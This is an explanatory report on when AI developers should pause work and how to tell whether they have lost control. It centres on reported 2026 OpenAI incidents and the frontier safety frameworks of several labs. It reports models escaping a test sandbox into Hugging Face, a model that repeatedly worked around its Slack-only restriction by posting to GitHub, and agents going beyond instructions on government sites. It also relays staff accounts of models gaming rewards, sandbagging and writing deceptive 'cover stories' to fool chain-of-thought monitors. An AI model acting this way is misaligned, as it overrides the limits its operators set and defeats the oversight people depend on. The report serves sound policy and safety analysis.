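# When AI developers should pause, and how to judge whether they have lost control of their systems

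## What a pause can stop, and who decides

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to one named activity: training a model, testing it, using it inside the company or releasing it. Safety work usually continues. The developer normally decides what to stop. This decision is hard when some staff say a system is unsafe but their managers are unsure, because the evidence is incomplete and stopping would delay work and cost money.

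Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, repeatedly had to decide whether to pause after its models acted outside the limits that staff had set. Staff warnings raised the question again in November. The first difficulty is that a model can do harm at several points in its development and use, and a pause at one may not prevent harm at the others.

### From training to release

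A large AI model is a very big set of numbers, called weights, that computers adjust during training. The model first learns to predict text. In a later stage, called a reinforcement learning (RL) run, the model tries tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Many of the tasks now require the model to work as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as code execution or web access. The model often writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and monitors search it for signs of bad behaviour.

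A model can act on other computers while it is still in training. Developers try to prevent this with a sandbox, an environment that cuts the model off from outside systems.

Internal deployment begins when a developer's own staff and systems start using a version that looks useful, even if the public never gets the model. External deployment means making the model available to customers or the public. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research; close monitoring and alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend, during internal deployment; and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same post, staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to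 the company's messages, code and infrastructure. Internal deployment therefore involves fewer users than a public release but gives the model much more privileged access.

The table shows what a developer can stop at each point. An unauthorized action is anything a model does outside the scope its operators allowed.

| Stage | What the developer can pause | Risk this removes | Risk this leaves |
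|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One RL run, or all training of the most capable models | New capabilities; unauthorized actions during the run | Earlier versions stay in use; thieves can still steal stored weights |
| Evaluation | Tests that give the model tools or network access | Unauthorized actions during tests | The model stays in use elsewhere, and staff lose the evidence the tests would give |
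| Internal deployment | Access for staff and company systems, in whole or for certain tools | Damage through the company's own code, accounts and research | Training and tests go on; released models stay available |
| External deployment, hosted by the developer | The release itself, or access for some or all customers | Misuse by customers; failures at scale | All use inside the company |
| External deployment, open weights | Future releases only | Whatever the next version would add | Every copy that people have already downloaded |

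The last row is the only one where a stop comes too late by design. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommended practices for developers from Partnership on AI, warns that after an open release the original developers "will in effect be unable to decommission" systems that others build on the weights. A pause on evaluation may also stop the tests that would have shown the model to be safe.

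### What a withheld release leaves running

Outsiders mostly see the release decision. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had voiced security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. NPR described a delay and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described a choice not to release the model, but in both accounts OpenAI stopped a release.

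Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain's statement more fully. She said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as outside, then added, "But when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". The "but" implies that the bar is higher for release than for internal use. There are decent reasons for such a gap, since a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than it can watch the public, but it means that a model that fails the bar for release could still be used inside the company.

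Two disclosures in July 2026 show why this matters. Both concerned models that the public never had, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* pointed out. In one case, models taking a test of hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools and data. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer this was like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and landing on people who were never passengers. In the other case, OpenAI had built a model to work alone for long periods and had told it to communicate only through Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead posted to public pages on the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had stopped when they met such a restriction, but this one "often kept trying", according to OpenAI, quoted in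 NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*.

OpenAI responded to the GitHub case by pausing internal deployment of the model, and later resumed it in limited form. One OpenAI employee remarked that the company had taken down "a well loved system" and slowed its own research by doing so, a comment that the blogger thezvi quoted with approval in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. But thezvi doubted the remedy, arguing that if a model will get around its instructions whenever it can, catching each attempt is a stopgap that becomes less effective as the model improves.

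Transformer listed further dangers of internal use: a malicious employee with access to a version that lacks safety training, a thief from outside, and a model that secretly sabotages the code its developers use to build the next one. The last is a hypothesis about what a capable model could do, but it is somewhat plausible because models now write so much of that code, over 80% of it at OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

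### A dangerous model and a company out of control

Discussions of these cases tend to merge two questions. Is this model dangerous? And is this company still in control of its models?

Developers test a model to judge whether it is dangerous, which depends on what it can do and how it tends to behave. Institutional control, by contrast, is a company's ability to know what its systems do, to stop them, and to have its decisions about them carried out. More testing of the model will not establish whether the company has that ability. Someone has to examine the records of what was running, find out who or what was watching, and check whether an order to stop takes effect.

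The phrase "loss of control" blurs the distinction between what a model can do and whether its developer controls it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines it as risk from humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which seems to describe the company's situation. But the framework's three tiers, which OpenAI calls largely exploratory, rank the model's abilities. At the lowest tier, a model deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. At the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. At the top tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control. A developer could therefore place all its models in the lowest tier and still not know what some of its agents had recently done.

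California used the phrase the other way round, as an accusation against a company. When the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and he blamed a culture that puts growth first, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. These are allegations from one side of a lawsuit.

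How dangerous a model is and whether its developer controls it are separate questions. A developer can be fully in control of a very dangerous model if the model is tightly isolated and the monitors and stop order work. It may have less control over a mediocre model that has broad permissions in a part of the network nobody watches. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a gap of this second kind, which existed regardless of which model was running. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs (those of its most capable models), which it thought were the riskiest, and had not monitored all of the other runs in which models used tools.

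What a developer should pause depends on what has gone wrong. If the problem is one model, the developer can stop that model. If the developer doesn't know what is running or whether its monitors would detect a problem, stopping one model won't fix that, and it makes more sense to pause a whole class of activity. OpenAI did something like this right after the Hugging Face incident. The company says it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

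### Who advises, who decides, who can overrule

This section uses OpenAI as its example because the company has published its chain of decision. The main source is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In August 2026 the company said it would revise the policy.

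The research leads are closest to the evidence. Those for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its central Preparedness team in July, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputes this. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report and not a strong source, adds that a July reorganisation put the safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the move by saying that safety engineers would have a say earlier in model design. The worry is that the people who assess a model then answer to the organisation that builds it.

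These teams have some stop authority, the recognised power to halt an activity without asking first. Under rules OpenAI described in August, a top-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Staff low in the organisation can therefore start an emergency stop, but longer stops and decisions to proceed despite a known risk go to more senior people.

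The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, then reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions. Its role is to advise. Executives appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair.

Under OpenAI's policy, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". That person may decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot delay a decision by withholding its advice.

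The board of directors oversees the executives and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Altman was one of the four directors who led the committee when OpenAI (2024) announced it. According to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board the committee belongs to, Zico Kolter now chairs it and its remit covers all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* records that the committee reviewed the safety assessment for the launch of the o1 model.

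Any employee can raise a concern about a breach of the policy and ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material. But if the chief executive wants to continue despite staff doubts about a system, only the board can stop him, and it would first have to find out about them.

A second, less visible weakness is that the formal process starts from a proposed deployment, which can include an agent that only staff will use, and is used to judge whether that deployment is safe enough. This suits the question of whether a model is dangerous. Institutional control comes up only indirectly, when someone cites effective oversight as a reason to approve a particular launch. The process doesn't require anyone to ask whether the company as a whole still knows what its systems are doing.

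### Two precedents, and the events of 2026

OpenAI made an early and much-discussed decision of this kind in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, impersonation and spam. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the caution a publicity stunt. Withholding the model did address the danger OpenAI feared, because GPT-2 only produced text and the danger came from outside users. Withholding an agent would address much less of the danger, because an agent can also cause harm through its own actions.

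In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The proposed pause applied to training across the whole industry and would have left GPT-4 itself in use. Prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter. No leading developer announced a halt in response, and developers instead wrote their own policies. The first version of OpenAI's framework, which set up the Safety Advisory Group, dates from December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

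In the pauses of 2026, a single company stopped parts of its own work, some of it in the middle of training, mostly because something had already gone wrong. Neither precedent matches this very closely. The main dates are listed below.

- July: OpenAI discloses that it paused internal deployment of an unreleased model that kept working around its restrictions.
- July, a day later: OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face during a test.
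- 7 August: OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model and pauses some of the work, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported.
- 18 August: OpenAI announces a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models intended for release.
- 12 September: Altman matches a pledge by Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the developer, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
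- 20 September: a model in training gains limited internet access, and OpenAI then halts training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, by IT之家's account.
- 25 September: OpenAI discloses that its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites, and hours later says it has paused training, as told in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.
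- 28 September: OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra.
- 29 September: OpenAI proposes guidelines for safer RL training, which leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted.
- 9 November: OpenAI introduces Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on the page OpenAI's *Safety*.
- 16 November: OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. California files its lawsuit at about the same time.
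- 18 November: OpenAI publishes its account of how it manages risk from training to release.

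## Setting the conditions for a pause in advance

A developer that waits for a crisis before deciding when to stop will decide under pressure to continue. By then it has spent months on the model, customers are expecting a release and rivals are still training theirs. These pressures are concrete, while the danger is usually an estimate that colleagues dispute. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, describes the company's September pause as having come "at a real competitive cost". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who wrote the post, add that they increasingly make such decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards.

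A trigger is a condition that a developer writes down in advance and that requires a pause or a review once it is met. Most of its value comes from being written before the developer knows what it would have to give up to comply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the logic as two linked measurements, one of the risk, such as how capable a model is at hacking, and one of how well the safeguards work. If the risk crosses its threshold, the safeguards have to reach a threshold of their own. If they can't, the developer should pause development or deployment until they can.

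The drawback is that whoever writes a trigger has to guess. OpenAI wrote the first version of its Preparedness Framework well before its models came near the levels described in it, and by August 2026 it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Some revision is reasonable, but a company could also revise a trigger to avoid having to pause, so it matters who can see the change and what reasons the company gives.

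### Five kinds of trigger

The most common trigger for a pause is a model reaching a specified capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. A model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent. In biology, for instance, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and a Critical model lets an expert create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI's staff run automated tests with score levels fixed beforehand. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to make the system fail.

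A developer can avoid setting off this trigger by testing gently, which makes a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI tries to prevent this by testing a version that almost never refuses, and it treats any single result as a lower bound on ability. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blogger ailabwatch objected that a safety threshold needs an upper bound, which a developer could get by adding a buffer to the score, and that OpenAI mentions no buffer. The model can also distort the result by sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than in real use. Loose wording also leaves room for argument. For example, ailabwatch could not tell whether the biology threshold meant helping 0.01% of novices or all of them.

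A precise threshold may come too late. Under one of OpenAI's two definitions, self-improvement is Critical when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace holds for several months. That is fairly easy to measure, but only after several months of the acceleration the developer was worried about. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Its other definition, a research agent better than any human scientist, is an earlier sign but much harder to measure.

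A developer can also tie a pause to its safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of jobs involving its Astra model paused until engineers had moved them into more strongly isolated environments. The company's own staff check whether each job has the controls on a list. It is harder to tell whether an existing safeguard has failed. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff should name a safeguard for each way a model could cause severe harm, along with a method of measuring how well it works and a pass mark. One suggested method is to train an agent to misbehave and count how often the monitors catch it.

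A developer can game a safeguard trigger by picking an easy test or a low pass mark, but OpenAI's framework also gives staff broader discretion. To show that a misaligned model is safe enough, they can rely on "one or more" of five claims: that it can't act alone, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, that people and monitors oversee it effectively, or that it lacks the access to do harm. As ailabwatch pointed out, OpenAI doesn't say which of these would be enough or how sure anyone has to be. The overall standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is general enough to suit any model and so gives little help in deciding whether a particular one is safe enough. If OpenAI finds that a safeguard isn't working, the framework commits it to a review but not to stopping in the meantime.

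Incidents leave less room for argument, because something has already happened. In July, for example, OpenAI paused work across its research clusters after the Hugging Face break-in. In such cases, staff measure severity. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a response plan in which reports can come from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press. Internal teams then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident and how serious it is, investigate it and, "if necessary", contain it. OpenAI gives no level of severity at which a whole class of work must stop, so the July pause looks like a decision made at the time. OpenAI's later 30-minute alert rule is closer to a real trigger, although it applies to one activity at a time.

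The company that suffers an incident usually also classifies it, so staff can log an escape as an infrastructure fault or record one serious event as several small ones. A developer with poor monitoring will also report few incidents, so a clean record may mean very little. An incident trigger should therefore cover near misses, such as a model that tried to leave its sandbox and failed, because the safeguards have already failed by the time there is actual damage.

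A newer idea is to pause when monitorability is lost. A developer would have to stop if its monitors could no longer detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, even if nobody had yet seen the model do anything wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits and made a version of this condition the test for passing the first threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold.

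The proposal needs a measure of capability and a measure of monitorability. OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure of capability, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model has a perplexity of 10, its prediction of the next word or part of a word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely options, so lower is better. The natural measure of monitorability is recall, the share of bad actions that a monitor catches. If testers plant 100 violations and the monitor flags 90 of them, its recall is 90%. OpenAI's post gives no pass mark.

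Perplexity and recall both have weaknesses. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI has published its perplexity figures, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code. A developer could unintentionally make recall misleading by training a model with rewards for reasoning that looks clean to the monitor. The model may then learn to write clean reasoning without changing its behavior, which would make the monitor less useful than its score suggests.

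The strictest trigger for a pause is missing evidence of safety, because work stays stopped until someone produces that evidence. OpenAI used this trigger in August when it held back its largest planned frontier RL run. The company said it would first run smaller training jobs and evaluations to see how the model behaved, check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". It didn't say publicly how much evidence would be enough, and the decision would fall to people who work for the company that wants the run to go ahead.

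Good behaviour in tests is the easiest evidence to collect, and ailabwatch thinks OpenAI relies on it too much. A model that was trying to deceive its developers could take harmful actions so rarely that none turned up in testing. A model that did something harmful once in 100,000 tasks, for example, would have about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure. Under its governance framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Those conditions would make good triggers for a pause if OpenAI published them and committed to stopping when any of them was met.

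### What the developers have promised

Most of today's written conditions for a pause go back to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed voluntary commitments. Each agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to explain how it would stay below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below that level. In a progress update written before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness Framework as the way it manages frontier risk (OpenAI, 2025).

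OpenAI's framework still contains the plainest stop rule of the three big developers. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model is Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Under an exception for what OpenAI calls marginal risk, it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. ailabwatch liked the requirement to admit the change publicly but did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals.

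The halt rule is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The governance framework bars the company from deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high and allows continued development where the risk is acceptable, but it has no equivalent of the explicit halt rule. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. Because a law of this kind penalizes companies for breaking their own commitments, it gives them some reason to promise less.

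Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Staff run early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels, and the company then prepares a response. In the February 2025 version, that response "may" include putting deployment or further development on hold. Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A September 2025 revision extended the company's safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

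Anthropic once had the strongest pledge to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promises public safety goals and regular reports on risk. It would still consider delaying development, but only if it had a significant lead over competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe to be serious.

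Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones set the pace of development, and the world may end up no safer. Tests were also less decisive than the company had hoped, and often didn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. A single company probably couldn't achieve the security needed at the highest levels, and governments had mostly not introduced the regulation that Anthropic had expected to follow its example. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that he didn't think it would help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

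Critics replied that the new policy removes the obligation to pause when rivals are close, which is when a pledge matters most because a company is most tempted to continue. Chris Painter of METR, one of the outside assessors that later signed an agreement with OpenAI, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever triggering a warning.

The critics seem right about how much the new text commits Anthropic to. Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious, but it supports a conditional exception, like OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, better than it supports removing the rule. Even after dropping the pledge, Anthropic had decided by late November 2026 to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom, and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. But nobody outside the company could have predicted that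 delay from the policy or held Anthropic to it.

| Developer and text | What has to stop | Threshold | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Release of a High model; further development of a Critical one | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cyber, or self-improvement | Rivals' weaker safeguards; the chief executive can accept remaining risk |
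| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | No automatic halt to development | A delay depends on a significant lead together with a serious risk of catastrophe | No pledge to delay without the lead |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 versions | Release, until a review accepts the safeguards; a hold on development is optional | Critical Capability Levels | Its own measures may depend on what rivals adopt |

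No replacement for OpenAI's 2025 text seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Each developer received a percentage score on each criterion, with supporting quotations, the graders' reasoning and a suggested improvement.

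The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall can't be blamed on immature science. The gap between the best existing practice and the median developer was widest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. Seven of the 12 developers got zero for internal audit.

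The graders found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss putting development on hold, and that it isn't clear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Developers used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This is a serious defect in a trigger for a pause, because an outsider can't tell whether the company has met the condition, and staff who want to stop can't prove that it has.

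The study also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. ailabwatch gives the example of OpenAI, whose first Preparedness Framework promised that qualified independent parties would audit its capability test results. He says OpenAI ignored that promise. The 2025 version provides for outside evaluation only if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it, which ailabwatch called weaker but more honest.

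Such a score measures what a company has written, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents. The graders acknowledge this, and also say they scored whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. The ranking is also out of date, since Anthropic ranked first two months before it removed the pledge to pause.

### Astra and the burden of proof

OpenAI's framework faced its hardest test so far in August 2026. In the few days before 7 August, the company ran internal evaluations of Astra, an upcoming model, and found large advances in coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, after also considering experts' views, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

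A model can meet the Critical cyber threshold in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI doesn't define "many", so deciding whether a model met the first condition would have required judgement even with complete test results. OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High threshold.

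OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It tightened isolation, cut back network and tool access, and strengthened protection of the model's weights. It also monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, which added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity covered. OpenAI said it would arrange testing with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Eleven days later, some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements, while much of the rest was still paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

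Then, on 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that after more tests it believed Astra did meet the Critical threshold. If the rule had been to act only once someone had shown that the model was Critical, OpenAI could have waited another 25 days to apply the stricter controls, and Astra would have trained and run under weaker ones during that time.

The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions, depending on where a rule places the burden of proof. Suppose testers put the chance that a model has crossed a danger threshold at 40%. A rule that requires 90% confidence that the model has crossed it would let the developer continue. A rule that requires 90% confidence that the model has not crossed it would make the developer stop, because confidence in that is only 60%.

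The burden of proof also affects how much a developer wants to know about a model's dangers. If a model counts as safe until someone shows otherwise, a developer can skip a difficult test and continue, avoiding results that might force it to stop. Requiring the developer to rule out the danger removes part of this incentive to avoid difficult tests, because skipping them would also mean stopping.

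OpenAI had adopted this approach before Astra. In its May 2026 governance framework, it wrote that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Anthropic did much the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. The drawback is that a harmless model may stay restricted for months if the available tests can't show that it is safe. A company in that position will be tempted to loosen its standard for ruling something out, or to drop the rule.

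Whether OpenAI did what its framework required is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. But the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model unless it has already specified what Critical safeguards are. In April 2025 it had not specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model came near that level. In August, OpenAI apparently read the framework as allowing work to continue if it met stricter requirements, once the company had set them. That reading is defensible, particularly as OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. Still, the company had set the threshold in advance but wrote much of the response only in the weeks when it needed one, while a valuable model was being delayed.

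### A trigger that leaves less room

A usable trigger specifies the response as well as the threshold. The table compares a vague trigger for loss of monitorability with a more exact one. Both are invented, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | How effective monitoring is | The share of 500 planted violations that the monitor catches, using a test set the training team has never seen |
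| Threshold | A significant decline | Testers cannot show, at 95% confidence, that the true catch rate is at least 95% |
| Owner | Leadership | A named head of monitoring, outside the training team, with a named deputy |
| Deadline | In good time | 48 hours after each new version of the model first gets tools; a missing result counts as a failure |
| Required action | Consider appropriate steps, which may include a pause | Suspend the RL run and all tool use by that version within one hour; isolated safety tests may continue |
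| Condition for lifting the pause | When adequate safeguards are in place | A written account of the cause, then two passes in a row on new test sets; any exception needs the chief executive's signature and goes to the board the same day |

The threshold in the right-hand column puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the monitor catches 480 of the 500 planted violations, or 96%, the run still stops, because with a sample of this size the true rate could easily be below 95%. The monitor would need to catch about 485 to pass. The training team can't argue that the result was close enough, and it gains nothing by testing late. It could still benefit if the planted violations were too easy, so the people who write them should include behaviour from recent incidents and should not report to anyone responsible for the training schedule.

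## How much weight to give staff who doubt a system

Written triggers cover only the failures that somebody anticipated. The people who work with a model every day may be the first to notice a different problem, or may simply stop trusting the system. Their managers then have to decide how much weight to give that doubt.

The most prominent case so far became public on 24 November 2026. In *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

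According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything the public can use, and in internal tests these models have become difficult or even impossible to contain. The sources gave two technical reasons. First, more capable models are better at cheating for rewards in reinforcement learning runs, including by getting around safety guardrails. Second, the chain of thought is becoming less useful for monitoring, because the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people watching them.

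Some of the insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only, but Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* noted that researchers warned this carries risks too. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profit over safety.

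An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson cited a recent model whose initial training Anthropic had delayed to allow more time for security. In the replies that Mills quoted, neither company denied that its staff held these views or said whether it could control the models in question.

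Mills's article is good evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies but weak evidence about any particular model. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* pointed out that she names none of the employees. She doesn't identify the models they were worried about either, so a reader can't tell whether a source had tested one of them or only heard about it from a colleague. The "more than two dozen" people who described the debates include some from outside the companies, and may include some who think the models are fine. Nobody has said how many colleagues would disagree with the doubters.

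### Worries about the pace, and claims about one system

Four months earlier, a much larger group of staff had signed an open letter on a different issue, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version had 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, and the count passed 1,200 soon afterwards. The signers warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace this work deliberately.

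A signature on the AI employees' open letter carries little information about what the signer thinks of any existing model. The signers wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explained. The headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, went further than the letter did. The signers also disagreed with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter's wording was good politics. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi admired it because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether the time to act had come.

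Jacob Coxon was much blunter when he announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. The 27-year-old researcher had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Coxon thought the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

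Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed in his job. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But Coxon told Mills (2026), in an earlier *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His concern was about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

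The letter and most of Coxon's case are about the pace of the whole field. Someone could agree with all of it and still think that every model now in use is safe enough. A claim about a particular system is different. It might be that the latest version of a model tampers with its own logs, or that its monitor missed 14 of 50 planted violations. (Both examples are invented.)

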